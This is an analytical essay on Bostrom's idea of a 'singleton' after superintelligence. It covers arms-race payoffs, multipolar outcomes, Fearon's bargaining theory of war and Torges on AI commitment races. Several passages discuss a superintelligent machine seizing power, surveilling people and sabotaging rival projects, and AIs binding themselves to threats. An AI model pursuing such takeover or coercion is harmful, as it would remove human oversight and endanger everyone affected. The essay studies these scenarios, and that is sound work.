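# Coordination Failures After Superintelligence and the Case for a Singleton

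## The argument and the ideas it rests on

The philosopher Nick Bostrom uses the word "singleton" for a world order with a single decision-making agency at the highest level and no rival able to threaten it. A democratic world republic, a world dictatorship, or a machine so powerful that nobody could thwart its plans could each be a singleton. Bostrom groups these different arrangements together because each could settle certain conflicts that a world of independent powers might never settle. Arms races are the clearest example.

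The idea entered the debate about artificial intelligence because machines far more capable than people could give one group enough of a lead to rule everyone else, or could end up in the hands of several groups, none of them dominant. Much writing on AI risk concentrates on whether the machines will do what their makers want. The case for a singleton starts from a different worry, that even if the machines do exactly what their makers want, many makers acting separately might still ruin the future.

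### Terms

In *Superintelligence* (2014), Bostrom defines a superintelligence as an intellect far better than humans at almost every kind of mental work that anyone cares about. A chess program that beats every grandmaster does not qualify, because it cannot do other mental work, such as drafting a contract or planning a vaccination campaign. His earlier essay *Predictions from Philosophy?* (1997) used the best living humans as the standard of comparison and counted wisdom and social skill along with science. It allowed for different kinds of superintelligence, such as a large network of computers or a chemically enhanced brain, but the later debate mostly assumes software.

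The takeoff, or transition, is the period in which machine intelligence goes from roughly human level to superintelligence. Katja Grace, who led an online reading group on Bostrom's book, set out his three speeds in *Superintelligence 6* (2014): a slow takeoff lasts decades or centuries, a moderate one months or years, and a fast one minutes to days. Bostrom models the rate at which a system's intelligence grows as the effort going into improving it divided by how hard it is to improve. Growth therefore explodes if the system starts doing most of the work on itself while the difficulty stays level. A laboratory's six-month lead over its competitors matters little if the takeoff lasts thirty years, but may be decisive if it lasts a week. Bostrom thought a fast or moderate takeoff likely. Grace was not persuaded, and thought the most disputable step was the one from human level to the point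 where a machine's own work drives most of its further progress.

A decisive strategic advantage is a lead in technology and other resources large enough to allow complete world domination. History offers no clear example, though people have proposed some. In the comments under Grace's *Superintelligence 7* (2014), one reader suggested the American monopoly on atomic bombs just after 1945. Another replied that the Soviet Union had survived losing much of its territory, army and factories in 1941 and 1942, and that losing a few more cities would not have broken it. Grace's own comment, which applies better to AI, was that even if the United States could have dominated the world that way, a small group inside it would have found that hard to do.

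If nobody gains such an advantage, or nobody uses it, the result is a multipolar outcome, in which several independent powers remain after the takeoff and none can overrule the rest. For example, three states might each have their own superintelligent systems, which could do the others terrible damage but could not disarm them. In the reading group's *Superintelligence 17* (2015), Grace points out that such a world could come about by itself or because people deliberately arranged it for safety. She adds that the little space Bostrom's book gives to multipolar worlds probably does not reflect a wider consensus. The economist Robin Hanson is perhaps the most vocal advocate of the view that a multipolar outcome is more likely.

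The last term is existential risk. Bostrom (2002), in *Existential Risks*, applies it to any threat that would either wipe out intelligent life originating on Earth or permanently and drastically reduce what it could become. By this definition, a nuclear war between India and Pakistan would be a catastrophe but not an existential one, because humanity could eventually recover. Bostrom also counts worlds in which people or their successors live on indefinitely without most of what was worth having. His examples support both sides of the argument over a singleton. They include the slow erosion of human values through evolutionary competition, which he thinks a singleton might prevent, and a repressive world government that nobody can ever remove, which would be a singleton.

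### A coordination problem in numbers

In a coordination problem, parties acting separately bring about a result that all of them like less than one they could have reached together. Arms races are an example. Suppose two powers, A and B, must each decide whether to build a new weapon, and we score the results from 0 (worst) to 4 (best). The scores are invented, and only their order matters.

| | B refrains | B arms |
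|---|---|---|
| **A refrains** | A gets 3, B gets 3 | A gets 0, B gets 4 |
| **A arms** | A gets 4, B gets 0 | A gets 1, B gets 1 |

If B refrains, A gets 3 by refraining too, or 4 by arming and dominating an unarmed neighbour. If B arms, A gets 0 by refraining, or 1 by arming. Arming is better for A whatever B does, and the same is true for B. So both arm and get 1 each, although both would prefer the 3 they would each get if both refrained.

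Foresight does not help much, because neither side has made a mistake. Bostrom observes in *Existential Risks* that people predicted the nuclear arms race between the United States and the Soviet Union and it happened anyway. An unenforceable promise does not help either, since each side could promise to refrain and then break its promise to get the payoff of 4. Economists and political scientists call this a commitment problem, meaning that a party cannot commit to its future actions in a way that others can trust.

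Now suppose that an agency above both powers can detect arming and takes 2 points from anyone who does it. Arming against an unarmed neighbour then yields 2 instead of 4, which is worse than the 3 from refraining. Arming against an armed neighbour yields −1, which is worse than the 0 from refraining. Both sides therefore refrain, and the agency never has to impose the penalty. A singleton could do this because of its position. A treaty could too, if both sides believed in its inspections and penalties. Much of the disagreement in later sections is about whether anything short of a single top authority can provide credible inspections and penalties.

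The table also leaves out the fact that real rivals meet repeatedly. A power that expects to deal with its neighbour next year has a reason to cooperate this year. That reason is strong in trade but much weaker where a single move, such as a successful first strike, can end the rivalry.

### Where the question comes from

Bostrom was using the word "singleton" by 1998. That September, in a mailing-list reply to the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky, Bostrom (1998) defined a singleton as a power that faces no external competition. He used "singleton thesis" for the forecast that a permanent one would form before very long. In another message that November, he said he was still looking for a really good definition, but he contrasted a singleton with the race to colonise space described in a paper by Hanson, in which the competitors burn up the resources they are racing for. Bostrom thought such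 a race incompatible with a singleton because it would be wasteful for the world as a whole.

The idea appeared in a journal in 2002. In a footnote to his later note on the subject, Bostrom traces it to informal remarks he published that year; these are most likely the closing points of the appendix to *Existential Risks*. The appendix imagines digital minds that can copy themselves almost instantly. Minds that spend resources on things that people value but that bring in no income lose ground to minds that don't. A society could tax the efficient minds to protect the others, but a neighbouring society without such a tax would outgrow it. Protecting the others may therefore require one independent agent at the highest level of organisation.

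In *What is a Singleton?*, published in a philosophy journal in 2006, Bostrom (2005) widened this into a general case. He names four problems that a singleton could solve: arms races, a wasteful race for space, extreme inequality after one party makes a technological breakthrough, and evolution in directions nobody wants. He also predicts that intelligent life from Earth will more likely than not form a singleton eventually, but he is much more guarded about whether anyone should try to bring one about.

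*Superintelligence* discusses both matters in the context of AI. Chapter 11 considers what life would be like in a multipolar world and whether its members might unite after the takeoff, for instance by treaty. Chapter 14 covers strategy, including how the speed of the takeoff and the degree of cooperation beforehand affect how many powers emerge. According to Grace's summary of the chapter in *Superintelligence 28* (2015), if a singleton is the default outcome, little cooperation before the takeoff might lead to a great deal of unity after it.

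*Will Humanity Choose Its Future?*, a more recent paper by Assadi, focuses on competition rather than on a singleton. It defines an "evolutionary future" as one that competition pushes in a direction almost no one would have chosen. Assadi's historical example is farming. Early farmers were more malnourished and had more disease than hunter-gatherers, but farming fed more people per acre, so farming societies won the fights over land and nearly everyone ended up a farmer. Assadi names three conditions that could stop this kind of process: a world government, strong coordination among several powers, or defences so strong that each community can ignore its competitors.

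### The six premises

These writings suggest an argument that goes further than any one of them:

1. Several independent powers may remain after the takeoff.
2. Some of the dangers they would face come from failure to coordinate, and could destroy most of the future's value.
3. Treaties and strong defences may not prevent this.
4. A singleton could.
5. The harm a singleton might do is smaller than the harm it prevents.
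6. So it is worth accepting some extra risk during the takeoff to make a singleton more likely.

The first four premises concern what may or could happen, so they are easy to grant. The fifth compares two quantities. The sixth reads as a conclusion, but it depends on a further comparison, between the benefit of a better chance at a singleton and the added takeoff risk. A reader can therefore accept the first four premises and still be far from accepting the sixth. Modest doubts also add up. Someone who gives each premise an 80% chance, assuming the earlier ones are true, should give all six together only about a 26% chance.

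Each can also fail on its own. Anyone who expects a fast takeoff and a single winner will reject the first, and then the extra risk achieves nothing, because a singleton will form anyway. Bostrom's own forecast that a singleton will eventually form also weakens the argument somewhat. The more confident one is in that forecast, the less sense it makes to take extra risks to create a singleton now, unless the damage would happen in the meantime.

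The second premise seems to conflict with the fact that competition has not yet forced everyone to adopt the same practices. Assadi notes that many countries restrict nuclear power more heavily than fossil fuels, although it is generally safer and looser rules would probably make them more competitive. He suspects that this freedom is temporary. Technology now changes too fast for any one set of practices to become universal, and most people live well above subsistence, but if growth and invention eventually stall, selection will have time to work. This is a reason to take the premise seriously, but it does not establish it, because Assadi's definition leaves open whether an unchosen future would be bad.

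Assadi's three conditions bear directly on the third premise, because two of them are alternatives to a singleton. If an evolutionary future is inevitable when all three are absent, its probability is at least the product of the chances that each is absent, given that the previous ones are absent. If each of those chances is one half, this minimum is one in eight. Assadi doesn't recommend a figure, but he argues that dismissing the danger altogether requires great confidence in at least one of these safeguards.

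The fourth premise is nearly true by definition, because Bostrom identifies singletons by their ability to solve global coordination problems. But a singleton may not choose to solve them, and a world dictator could end every arms race and then do something worse, so the argument depends mostly on the fifth premise. The main objection to that premise appears in the note. When a state goes bad, its neighbours can overtake it, take in its refugees or set it an example, but a singleton has no neighbours to do this.

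Someone could accept all of this and still reject the sixth premise because they think the downsides are too great. Assadi warns that trying to prevent an evolutionary future may raise other risks. Forethought's *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion*, which surveys the challenges that very rapid AI progress would bring, adds that some of them will arrive before any superintelligence whose goals match human intentions. A singleton that formed afterwards would be too late to help with those challenges.

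Bostrom's claim in the 2005 note is much weaker than these six steps. He gives "one reason" for favouring a singleton, provided it is "of a good type". Such a singleton would solve problems that "may be unsolvable" in a world with a large number of independent agencies at the top. Two or three superintelligent powers are not a large number, so the claim does not cover every multipolar outcome. He also does not assert the fifth premise. He says singletons could be good, bad or neutral, and that creating one by force could be costly and risky. In chapter 14 of *Superintelligence* he comes closer to the sixth step, because he counts a higher chance of a singleton as a point in favour of a faster takeoff. But Grace reports in *Superintelligence 27* (2015) that when he applies this to progress in computer hardware, he concludes that more hardware seems bad on balance, partly because a faster takeoff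 leaves people less opportunity to respond while it is under way.

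## What a singleton is and is not

Bostrom borrowed the word "singleton" from set theory, where it means a set with one member. According to the 2005 note, the agency at the top of a singleton can prevent any internal or external threat to its own existence and supremacy. It can also exert effective control over the major features of its domain, such as taxation and the allocation of territory.

A singleton needs both powers. The medieval Catholic Church collected tithes across much of Europe, which gave it something close to a power of taxation, but it could not stop Christian kings from fighting each other or, in the sixteenth century, from leaving the Church. For Bostrom, a singleton's domain must also include every power within reach. A small country that can keep out invaders and tax its own people is not a singleton, because other powers exist that it doesn't control. Two singletons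 could exist at the same time only if they were too far apart ever to affect each other.

Chapter 6 of *Superintelligence* uses a simpler definition. According to Grace's summary in *Superintelligence 8* (2014), "singleton" there means a power that is internally coordinated and has no opponents. Bostrom asks how capable such a power would have to be to eventually take over much of the accessible universe, if it were patient and careful about existential risks. He thinks the capability required is low enough that humanity already has the intelligence for it, though it lacks the coordination.

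The two definitions usually agree, but some cases satisfy only the leaner one, such as a world council that nobody happens to oppose but that could not enforce a tax. The cases below are judged by the two powers.

### States and world governments

A democratic world republic is a singleton if it has both powers. Elections don't disqualify it, because they can change the ministers without threatening the state, as they do in Portugal. But the republic would need powers that federations sometimes leave to their members. If every member country kept its own nuclear weapons, a country that lost a vote could ignore the result, and the republic would not really be a singleton.

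A world dictatorship is a singleton for the same reason, however badly it treats people. It is less clear whether a dictatorship was a singleton if it collapses when the dictator dies and the generals fight over the succession. On a strict reading it never was, even if it lasted forty years, because a singleton must be able to prevent *any* threat to itself. Bostrom probably doesn't mean that, because the note treats permanence as a further possibility that depends on surveillance and other security technology. It seems better to say that a singleton can deal with the threats of its own time, and that some singletons might end.

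Bostrom says that a world government on Earth is not a singleton if there are independent space colonies within reach. The colonies could arm themselves and refuse orders, so Earth would be one power among several. If Earth ruled the colonies, the whole would count as a singleton. Alien civilisations within reach would also disqualify Earth, so a government could rule all of humanity without knowing whether it was a singleton. Assadi credits the researcher Lukas Finnveden with the related point that the problems of competition would return whenever civilisations from different planets met.

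A dominant state that cannot stop its nuclear rivals is not a singleton either. Dialogue Review's *Superintelligent takeover* treats the American nuclear monopoly, which lasted until 1949, as an opportunity to create one. The monopoly did not itself make the United States a singleton, because in 1947 the country did not control Soviet territory, taxes or weapons research. Once rivals have nuclear weapons, greater wealth may not be enough to overrule them. Assadi points to North Korea, which has about a twentieth of South Korea's economy but far more than a twentieth of its political influence, because it has nuclear weapons and artillery that can hit Seoul. He thinks a coalition with 5% of world output and a nuclear arsenal might have significant leverage over a coalition with the other 95%.

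Some military writing uses "singleton" more loosely. *The Singleton Paradox*, an article from the US Marine Corps University, applies it to a superior AI that one nation or group might develop for its own defence and security. This is a different idea, because a country could have such a system and still face several dangerous rivals.

The United Nations today lacks both powers. Its Security Council can authorise the use of force, but any of the five permanent members can veto that, and the soldiers belong to the member states. Bostrom describes the UN and its predecessor, the League of Nations, as ambitious efforts to set up limited forms of world government. Assadi illustrates the limits with the International Atomic Energy Agency, the UN-linked body that inspects nuclear programmes. It helps countries with civilian nuclear power and withholds that help if it concludes that they are trying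 to build a bomb, but it cannot force them to stop. Assadi says that if global institutions ever become able to enforce their decisions directly, they will have become a world government.

### Cases without an ordinary ruler

Bostrom also counts as a singleton a superintelligent machine that enforces only a few background rules. It might guarantee everyone's security and otherwise interfere so little that people hardly noticed it. It qualifies because of what it could do, so a machine that could redraw every border but leaves borders to people still has the second power. In the comments under Grace's *Superintelligence 7*, Sebastian Hagen gave the example of an AI that lets human development continue as normal except when it has to block an existential catastrophe.

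A machine with narrow *abilities* is a different matter. In the same discussion, Diego Caleiro suggested that a singleton could be a specialist able only to counter abrupt changes in evolution, and that this might be enough to protect happiness and consciousness from ruthless competitors. The AI alignment researcher Paul Christiano replied that such a singleton would not be very important, and that he wasn't even sure what it would mean. Christiano seems right on the two-power definition, because a singleton would have to be able to defeat a hostile army to stay at the top for long, and a machine with that ability would hardly be a specialist.

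Even an AI that enforces only a ban on rival superintelligences might have to watch much of what everyone does. Another reader asked whether people would accept such an AI waging war on a secret, sealed-off project to build a rival. Hagen answered that "sabotage" or "containment" would be a better word than "war", since the AI could interfere with the rival's hardware without attacking any humans. But it would first have to find the hardware, which could require this surveillance.

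Bostrom's next example has no ruler. If all sufficiently advanced individuals and cultures turned out to accept fundamentally the same values or goals, he would treat those values, together with everyone who holds them, as an "agency" in a broad sense, and so as a singleton.

Whether universal agreement makes a singleton depends partly on what "the same values" means. If everyone cares most about their own family's wealth, they have the same values in one sense, but they will still fight over land. Conflict disappears only if they want the same result. In Assadi's illustration, a socialist and a conservative both want to educate the public by handing out political literature. They won't work together, even if pooling their money would pay for more of it, but two socialists would. Assadi also notes that people with shared preferences can still have trouble sharing information and overseeing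 group work, and that these difficulties could in principle be serious enough to produce an uncoordinated future. So universal agreement makes a singleton only if the people who agree can also act together.

The self-enforcing moral code starts from self-interest instead. The code requires followers to favour one another, so outsiders have a reason to join once enough people have done so. Suppose, for illustration, that a follower gives up 2 units of benefit a year by following the code, and that favourable treatment from the entire world would be worth 10. If a share *p* of the world follows the code, a new follower gains 10*p*, which is more than they give up once over a fifth of the world has joined.

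That assumes everyone can tell who really follows the code. Suppose followers detect a fake with probability *q*, and an undetected fake gets the full benefit without giving anything up. Following the code honestly is better than faking only if 10*pq* is greater than 2. If *q* is one half, more than two fifths of the world must join before honesty is the better choice. If *q* is one fifth or less, honesty is never better, even if everyone else is honest. This is why Bostrom says the spread of the code depends on how feasible monitoring and enforcement are, as well as on the number of early followers.

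Bostrom calls the result a singleton only if the code is also prescriptive enough to produce coordinated, goal-directed behaviour by world society as a whole. A universal ban on lying would not be enough, but a code that obliged its followers to disarm anyone who built a doomsday weapon, and to settle other large questions together, might be.

The hardest case, which Bostrom's note does not discuss, is two rival AIs with a treaty that neither can break. Leaving aside how anyone could enforce such a treaty, whether the two form a singleton depends on its terms. If it only forbids them from attacking each other, the world is still multipolar, because each makes its own decisions about everything else and neither has to stop a third power from rising. If it sets up a joint procedure for deciding all the major questions and requires both to enforce the results, the two AIs resemble the provinces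 of a federal state and probably form a singleton. If it settles everything in advance and cannot be amended, it fits the phrase "decision-making agency" badly, because nobody at the top makes decisions any more, although it resembles the moral code that Bostrom accepts as a singleton.

Assadi also finds the line between a world government and strong coordination among separate powers blurry. From 1781 to 1789 the United States operated under the Articles of Confederation, which left most power with the states, and he isn't sure whether it was one state or many. A worldwide confederation would raise the same doubt. Assadi quotes Yudkowsky's view that sufficiently intelligent agents can probably behave as a single agent even if someone tries to play them against each other. If that is true, a world with several superintelligences could become a singleton without any of them conquering the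 rest. Assadi is not convinced, because AIs that resemble scaled-up versions of today's machine learning systems may find their own code about as hard to read and modify as people find their brains.

### Why the concept is broader than world government

Social scientists often use the sociologist Max Weber's definition of a state: a community that successfully claims a monopoly of legitimate physical violence within a territory. Assadi extends this definition to a world state by removing the limit on territory. His "world" includes any part of space that humans or their successors control, so independent human colonies would make his world government incomplete, as they would make Bostrom's singleton incomplete.

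Many singletons would not be states in Weber's sense, however. A civilisation that had converged on the same goals might have no police, and a machine that had seized power might not claim legitimacy. *Singleton*, an encyclopedia entry written by members of the online forum LessWrong, points out that a singleton doesn't have to support a civilisation and might destroy one on coming to power. A machine alone on a dead planet would still be a singleton even though it governed nobody, because it would have no rivals and would control its whole domain.

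Bostrom's description of world government as "only one type of singleton among many" is slightly too broad, because some world governments are not singletons. By his own account, a government of Earth that faces independent colonies is not one, and a weak federation wouldn't be one either.

A singleton can contain many agents with different goals. Bostrom compares it to a liberal democratic state, whose citizens, companies and churches want incompatible things. The agents can compete as long as none of them can overthrow the order itself. Assadi notes that businesses competing for customers and politicians competing for votes may be doing so under rules that someone set up for a purpose, whereas competition in an evolutionary future emerges from uncoordinated actions and serves no coherent purpose. Bostrom suggests that a superintelligent singleton might even use evolutionary algorithms to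 increase the variety inside it, if that helped it reach its goals. He warns against assuming that every singleton would resemble a large bureaucracy, rigid and inclined to micromanage.

A single machine is not necessarily a single agency. In the comments under *Superintelligence 8*, one reader proposed running several "personalities" with slightly different goals on the same hardware, so that each could restrain the others. Another reader thought this would be fragile because a self-improving AI, unlike a human, could rewrite whatever switches it from one desire to the next. Each personality would then have a reason to steal the others' time. Until one won or they all reached an agreement, the machine would contain several competing agents.

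### Is the central claim true by definition?

A critic could object that the fourth premise, that a singleton could prevent the dangers of a divided world, only repeats the definition, since all singletons share the ability to solve global coordination problems. Bostrom thinks it is useful to have one word for such different arrangements because a species with this ability may develop very differently in the long run from one without it.

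The complaint is mostly right about "could". To stop the arms race in the previous section, an agency had to detect arming and impose a penalty large enough to outweigh the gain. An agency with both of Bostrom's powers can usually do this, but it may not know what to forbid. Assadi observes that choosing the future would take extensive knowledge of long-run consequences, and leaves open whether anyone can have it. A world government in 1950 could have banned CFCs, the refrigerants that damage the ozone layer, but would have had no reason to, because scientists did not discover the danger until the 1970s.

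The choice of definition matters for the claim that a singleton would solve coordination problems, as opposed to the claim that it could. Assadi says that a world government would make it possible to avoid an evolutionary future but would not guarantee it. The EA Forum's encyclopedia entry, which draws on Bostrom's book and on Toby Ord's *The Precipice*, says that humanity forms a singleton if it behaves roughly like a coherent agent. Suppose a world dictator could stop an arms race between two provinces but doesn't care enough to do it. If a singleton has to *behave* like one agent, this world arguably isn't a singleton, and the claim that a singleton would solve coordination problems becomes close to true by definition. If a singleton only needs the two powers, this world is one, and the claim is false in this case. The two-power reading is better for the argument because it leaves open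 whether a singleton would use its abilities.

A worse circularity can arise with the third premise, that treaties and strong defences may not be enough. A defender of singletons could say that the parties to every successful treaty had formed a singleton. The claim that only a singleton can solve global coordination problems could then never be false, and it would be no help in deciding what to build. Assadi cites the successful campaign to limit CFCs as coordination among states with no authority above them. Nobody would call the resulting world a singleton, so the campaign shows that at least some global coordination problems don't require one.

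This leaves Bostrom's narrower claim that certain fundamental problems may be unsolvable for a large number of independent powers. The claim could be wrong. Showing that it is right would require choosing a particular problem, such as an arms race in a new kind of weapon, working out the best arrangement that independent powers could make with the technology available to them, and showing that it would still fail. It is also an open question whether any real order could acquire both powers and would then use them well. Calling both a democratic republic and a dictatorship singletons helps in studying what they could do, because they have the same ability, but it gets in the way of asking how they would use it.

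### The singleton hypothesis

Bostrom's singleton hypothesis is that intelligent life from Earth will eventually form a singleton. He calls this an open question but thinks it more likely true than not. His first reason is a historical trend he takes from Robert Wright's *Nonzero*. People lived in hunter-gatherer bands, then chiefdoms, city-states and nation states, and now also have multinational organisations and regional alliances. Bostrom says that extending this trend leads to a singleton. Assadi describes a longer version of the argument that begins with single-celled organisms and continues through sponges, animals with specialised parts, and ant colonies and wolf packs to human societies.

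Bostrom's other reasons concern the future. Better surveillance, lie detection, communication and AI could make a singleton easier to create, and a decisive lead in AI could let one agency stop the others from catching up. Support for a singleton might also grow if coordination problems became more pressing, especially after a catastrophe, much as the League of Nations and the UN followed the two world wars. But Bostrom also allows that cryptography might make centralised control harder, and that people might sensibly resist a singleton if its drawbacks and risks outweighed the benefits.

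Bostrom's remark that a singleton might be perpetually stable may matter more than any of these, although he doesn't use it to argue for the hypothesis. Suppose a singleton has a 1% chance of forming in each century and, once formed, never ends. The chance that one exists is about 63% after 100 centuries and above 99% after 500. If instead each singleton has a 1% chance of collapsing in any century, the world would spend only about half of its time under one in the long run. These numbers are invented, and the chance of formation could fall towards zero if people spread to independent settlements too distant for anyone to govern. Assadi cites the expectation that in tens of billions of years the expansion of the universe will completely cut groups of galaxies off from each other. Each group might then contain its own singleton, or none.

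Assadi first replies to the trend argument by observing that no state has ever ruled the whole world and no organism has included all of life, at least since life's beginning. There have always been many competing entities. The trend is also less steady than it looks. The UN had 51 members when it began in 1945 and now has 193, largely because empires broke up. The last step might also differ from the earlier ones. Political units have often merged to face a common enemy, as the thirteen American colonies did against Britain, but a union of everybody would have no outsider to face.

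The lack of a world state so far is weaker evidence than it first appears, though, for a reason Assadi himself gives. For most of history, nobody had the technology to run a world government that could solve global coordination problems. Nobody could have governed both Peru and China in the year 1000, so the absence of a world state then is little evidence about the next thousand years. Both sides extrapolate from one history, and neither the growth in scale nor the lack of a world state settles the matter. Bostrom's "more likely true than not" is a modest forecast, but the trend alone doesn't firmly support even that.

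Assadi also points out that a world government that lasted a million years before breaking up into competing states would have ruled for only a tiny fraction of the time left before Earth stops supporting life. That fraction would be 0.1 percent on the common estimate that Earth has roughly a billion habitable years left. This wouldn't contradict the hypothesis, because a singleton would have formed, but competition could still shape almost all of the future. Anyone who relies on a singleton to protect what people value therefore needs a stronger forecast than Bostrom's, namely that one will form and last.

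Assadi also gives reasons why a singleton that relied on AI might last much longer than any past state. Human rulers die and their successors disagree with them, whereas AI systems need not age. They could use digital error correction to preserve detailed information about values, and if their goals drifted, it might be possible to reset them to an earlier state. Assadi doesn't claim that anyone can build such systems. Without them, a singleton that lasted a million years would be extraordinarily durable by historical standards.

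The singleton hypothesis does not specify when a singleton will form. Several powers could share the world for ten thousand years after the takeoff before one order absorbed them all, and Bostrom's forecast would still come true. The hypothesis is therefore consistent with the first premise, that several independent powers may remain after the takeoff. Whether the delay would matter depends on how much damage those powers could do in the meantime.

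## War, arms races and cheap mass destruction

The most direct way for several independent powers to ruin the future is to fight each other. Superintelligent advisers may not prevent this by pointing out that war destroys things both sides want, since human leaders have usually known that and fought anyway. In *Rationalist Explanations for War*, the political scientist James Fearon (1995) asked how war could happen even between states whose leaders were fully rational and acting for their states. That is close to asking whether it could happen between powers with superintelligent advisers.

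### The bargain that should exist

Suppose two powers, A and B, both claim a mineral-rich region. They agree that A would have a 60% chance of winning a war, that the winner would take the whole region, and that each side's losses from fighting would equal a tenth of the region's value. If the whole region is worth 100, A can expect 60 minus 10, or 50, from war, and B can expect 40 minus 10, or 30. Any peaceful division that gives A between 50 and 70 is therefore better for both than war. If they settle on 58 for A and 42 for B, A gets 8 more than it could expect from war and B gets 12 more.

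If A would win a war with probability *p*, and fighting would inflict losses of *a* on A and *b* on B, peace is better for both whenever A's share of the prize lies between *p* − *a* and *p* + *b*. The width of this range is *a* + *b*, so more destructive weapons leave more room for a deal. Fearon assumes only that each side has some true probability of winning, that neither side likes gambling for its own sake, and that the sides can divide the prize finely.

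This result rules out some familiar explanations of war. A does better by bargaining even when its expected winnings from war exceed its costs, as they do here. The lack of a world government doesn't explain war by itself either. Without one, nobody would stop A from attacking, but A would still rather have 58 than gamble for an expected 50. Anyone who thinks only a singleton can prevent war therefore has to show what stops the bargain.

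### Secrets and bluffs

One obstacle to a settlement is that each side knows things the other doesn't. Suppose A thinks it has a 75% chance of winning, B thinks its own chance is 60%, and war would cost each side 10 of the 100 at stake. A then wants at least 65 and B at least 50, so no division satisfies both. This happens whenever the two estimates add up to more than 100% by more than the combined cost of the war, measured as a share of the stakes.

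Fearon, following the game theorist John Harsanyi, assumes that two rational parties with the same information would reach the same estimate. Fully rational leaders could then apparently resolve their disagreement by sharing what they know, but they have reasons not to. A commander who reveals a plan of attack gives the enemy time to block it, and a weak side can gain by pretending to be strong.

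Secrets can cause a war even if both sides agree about who would win. Suppose B would lose either 2 or 20 by fighting, and A, which has to make one final demand, thinks these equally likely. A can safely demand just under 62, because war is worth at most 40 minus 2, or 38, to B. Demanding just under 80 works only if B would lose 20. If B refuses, there is a war, from which A expects 50. The larger demand is therefore worth about 65 on average, so A rationally accepts an even chance of war to make it. B can't prevent this by saying it would lose only 2, because a B that would lose 20 would say the same. Fearon proves that in a more general version of this game, such claims change neither the demand nor the risk of war, as long as A doesn't pick its demand at random.

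None of this predicts which disputes will end in war. *War Is in the Error Term*, a later article, argues that Fearon's conditions are necessary but not sufficient, and that explaining a particular war is like explaining why a coin came up heads. In the example, whether war breaks out depends on which kind of opponent B happens to be.

### Promises that don't hold

In the earlier case, both sides know that A would win with a probability of 60%. Suppose A holds 45 and threatens war, since it could expect 50 from fighting. B could offer a strip of land worth 10, which would give A 55 and leave B with 45. Both would prefer that to war. But suppose the strip contains the only mountain pass into B's territory, and holding it would raise A's chance of winning to 80%. A could then expect 70 from a war and B only 10, so A would make a new demand, and B would have to let it have at least 70 and perhaps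 nearly 90. B would end up with 30 at best, which is what it can expect from fighting now, so it has no reason to hand over the strip, and the two powers go to war even though both preferred the deal.

This is a commitment problem. A might sincerely promise to stop at 55, but B knows that A would have the power to ask for more and good reason to use it. Fearon's example is the Winter War of 1939. Stalin wanted some tiny Finnish islands in the Gulf of Finland, apparently to defend Leningrad, and the Finns refused largely because they expected him to use the islands to press for more. Fearon adds that the problem arises only if concessions come in large pieces. If the parties could trade the land in pieces too small to shift the military odds much, they could avoid the war.

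Strength can also shift without any concession. Suppose the region is worth 100 in total, a year's use of it is worth 10, and A's chance of winning will rise from 60% to 80% next year because its economy is growing faster. The most A can offer B for waiting is the whole region this year, worth 10. After that, A will be strong enough to take 90% of the remaining 90, leaving B with 9. B would get 19 by waiting but can expect 30 by attacking now. If A's chance were going to rise only to 62%, B would get about 35 by waiting and would keep the peace. B does better by attacking if A's chance will rise above about 68%.

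In this example B attacks because it fears the peace it would have to accept once A was stronger, even though it never expects A to attack. Fearon sees some of this motive in 1914, when German leaders were willing to risk a great war partly because Russia was growing stronger. Russia could have promised restraint in the Balkans, but nobody could have enforced the promise.

A large advantage from striking first can also make a bargain impossible. Suppose A and B both want something worth 100, war would cost each of them 10, and A would win with a probability of 75% if it attacked first but only 45% if B did. A could then expect 65 from a surprise attack and B could expect 45. These add up to 110, so no division of the 100 could give both sides as much as they expect from attacking. Fearon compares them to two gunslingers who would both rather live in peace than fight a duel, but who would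 each most like to shoot the other in the back. He doubts that this problem has often caused a war by itself, since the Europeans of 1914 believed strongly in striking first and yet had been at peace with the same weapons until that July. He thinks it more likely that first-strike advantages narrow the range of possible deals and so make the other obstacles more dangerous.

Some prizes, such as a throne, seem impossible to divide. Fearon thinks this seldom explains much, because rivals can offer side payments or draw lots, as Mafia families have done with construction contracts. Powell (2006) goes further and argues that the problem with indivisible prizes is really one of commitment. In the running example, a lottery that gave A a 60% chance of the throne would be worth 60 to A and 40 to B, which is better than war for both. But if B lost the draw, it would get nothing by accepting the result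 and could still expect 30 from fighting.

### What superintelligence would change

Superintelligent advisers would probably help most with misjudgement. Fearon suspects that leaders' limited ability to analyse a complicated world may cause more disagreement about relative strength than secrets do. If secrets mattered a lot, he reasons, an opponent's firmness in a crisis would sometimes convince leaders that their own chances were worse than they had thought, but he knew of no clear case of this. Advisers who forecast well and didn't mistake patriotic feeling for evidence might therefore prevent many wars.

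Secrets would remain, though, and might become more important. A cyberweapon is an extreme case, since demonstrating it may show the other side which vulnerability to fix.

Even perfect reasoning might not remove every honest disagreement. Stefan Torges of the Center on Long-Term Risk argues in *Coordination challenges for preventing AI conflict* that many different starting beliefs are reasonable and no rule of rationality selects one of them. In a system built by machine learning, those beliefs could depend on the random numbers used to start its training. One system might then make a serious threat that the other mistook for a bluff. If Torges is right, two superintelligent systems could study the same evidence and still disagree about who would win a war, contrary to the assumption Fearon took from Harsanyi.

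Torges also thinks they could disagree about what is fair. In the first example, both sides prefer any division that gives A between 50 and 70 to war, but they still have to choose one. One system might want to share the gains from peace equally, which gives A 60, while the other might want to come as close to equal shares as peace allows, which gives A about 51. An agent that accepts any offer even slightly better than war invites exploitation, so each system might have a fixed policy of refusing anything worse than its own idea of fairness. If A then insists on 60 and B on 49, they fight even though neither has misjudged anything. Torges suggests that AI systems could acquire such policies in training, by imitating people, or through a "commitment race".

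In a commitment race, each side hurries to bind itself before the other does. If A irrevocably commits to fight if it gets less than 69, and B finds out in time, B does best to accept 31. But B has the same reason to commit first, and if both do so at the same moment, they are locked into war. Machines that could make unbreakable commitments might use them to make treaties hold, but could also use them to make threats. Torges's simple model of the takeoff gives a similar result. If one developer is clearly ahead, the other can see what it has done and adapt, but in a close race each may have locked in its choices before seeing the other's.

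Torges draws his evidence about fairness from experiments on people. In the ultimatum game, one player proposes how to split a sum of money, and the other either accepts or leaves both with nothing. Torges reports that Joseph Henrich and colleagues found in 2005 that average offers were usually 42–48% among Western university students, but ranged from 25% to 57% across fifteen small-scale societies. He takes this as a hint that different upbringings teach different rules, and that AI systems with different training might diverge in the same way. Most studies also find that people cooperate less and compete more when they play against someone from another culture, but Torges points out that ordinary distrust of strangers could explain that.

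Torges accepts that very intelligent systems might agree on a common standard of fairness, but each possible standard favours one side, so choosing between them is another bargain that could fail in the same way. He thinks today's developers are better placed to choose one, because they can't yet tell which standard would favour them. They could train compatible systems or build one system together. If he is right, better forecasts can make agreement harder, because each side can see more precisely what it would lose by compromising.

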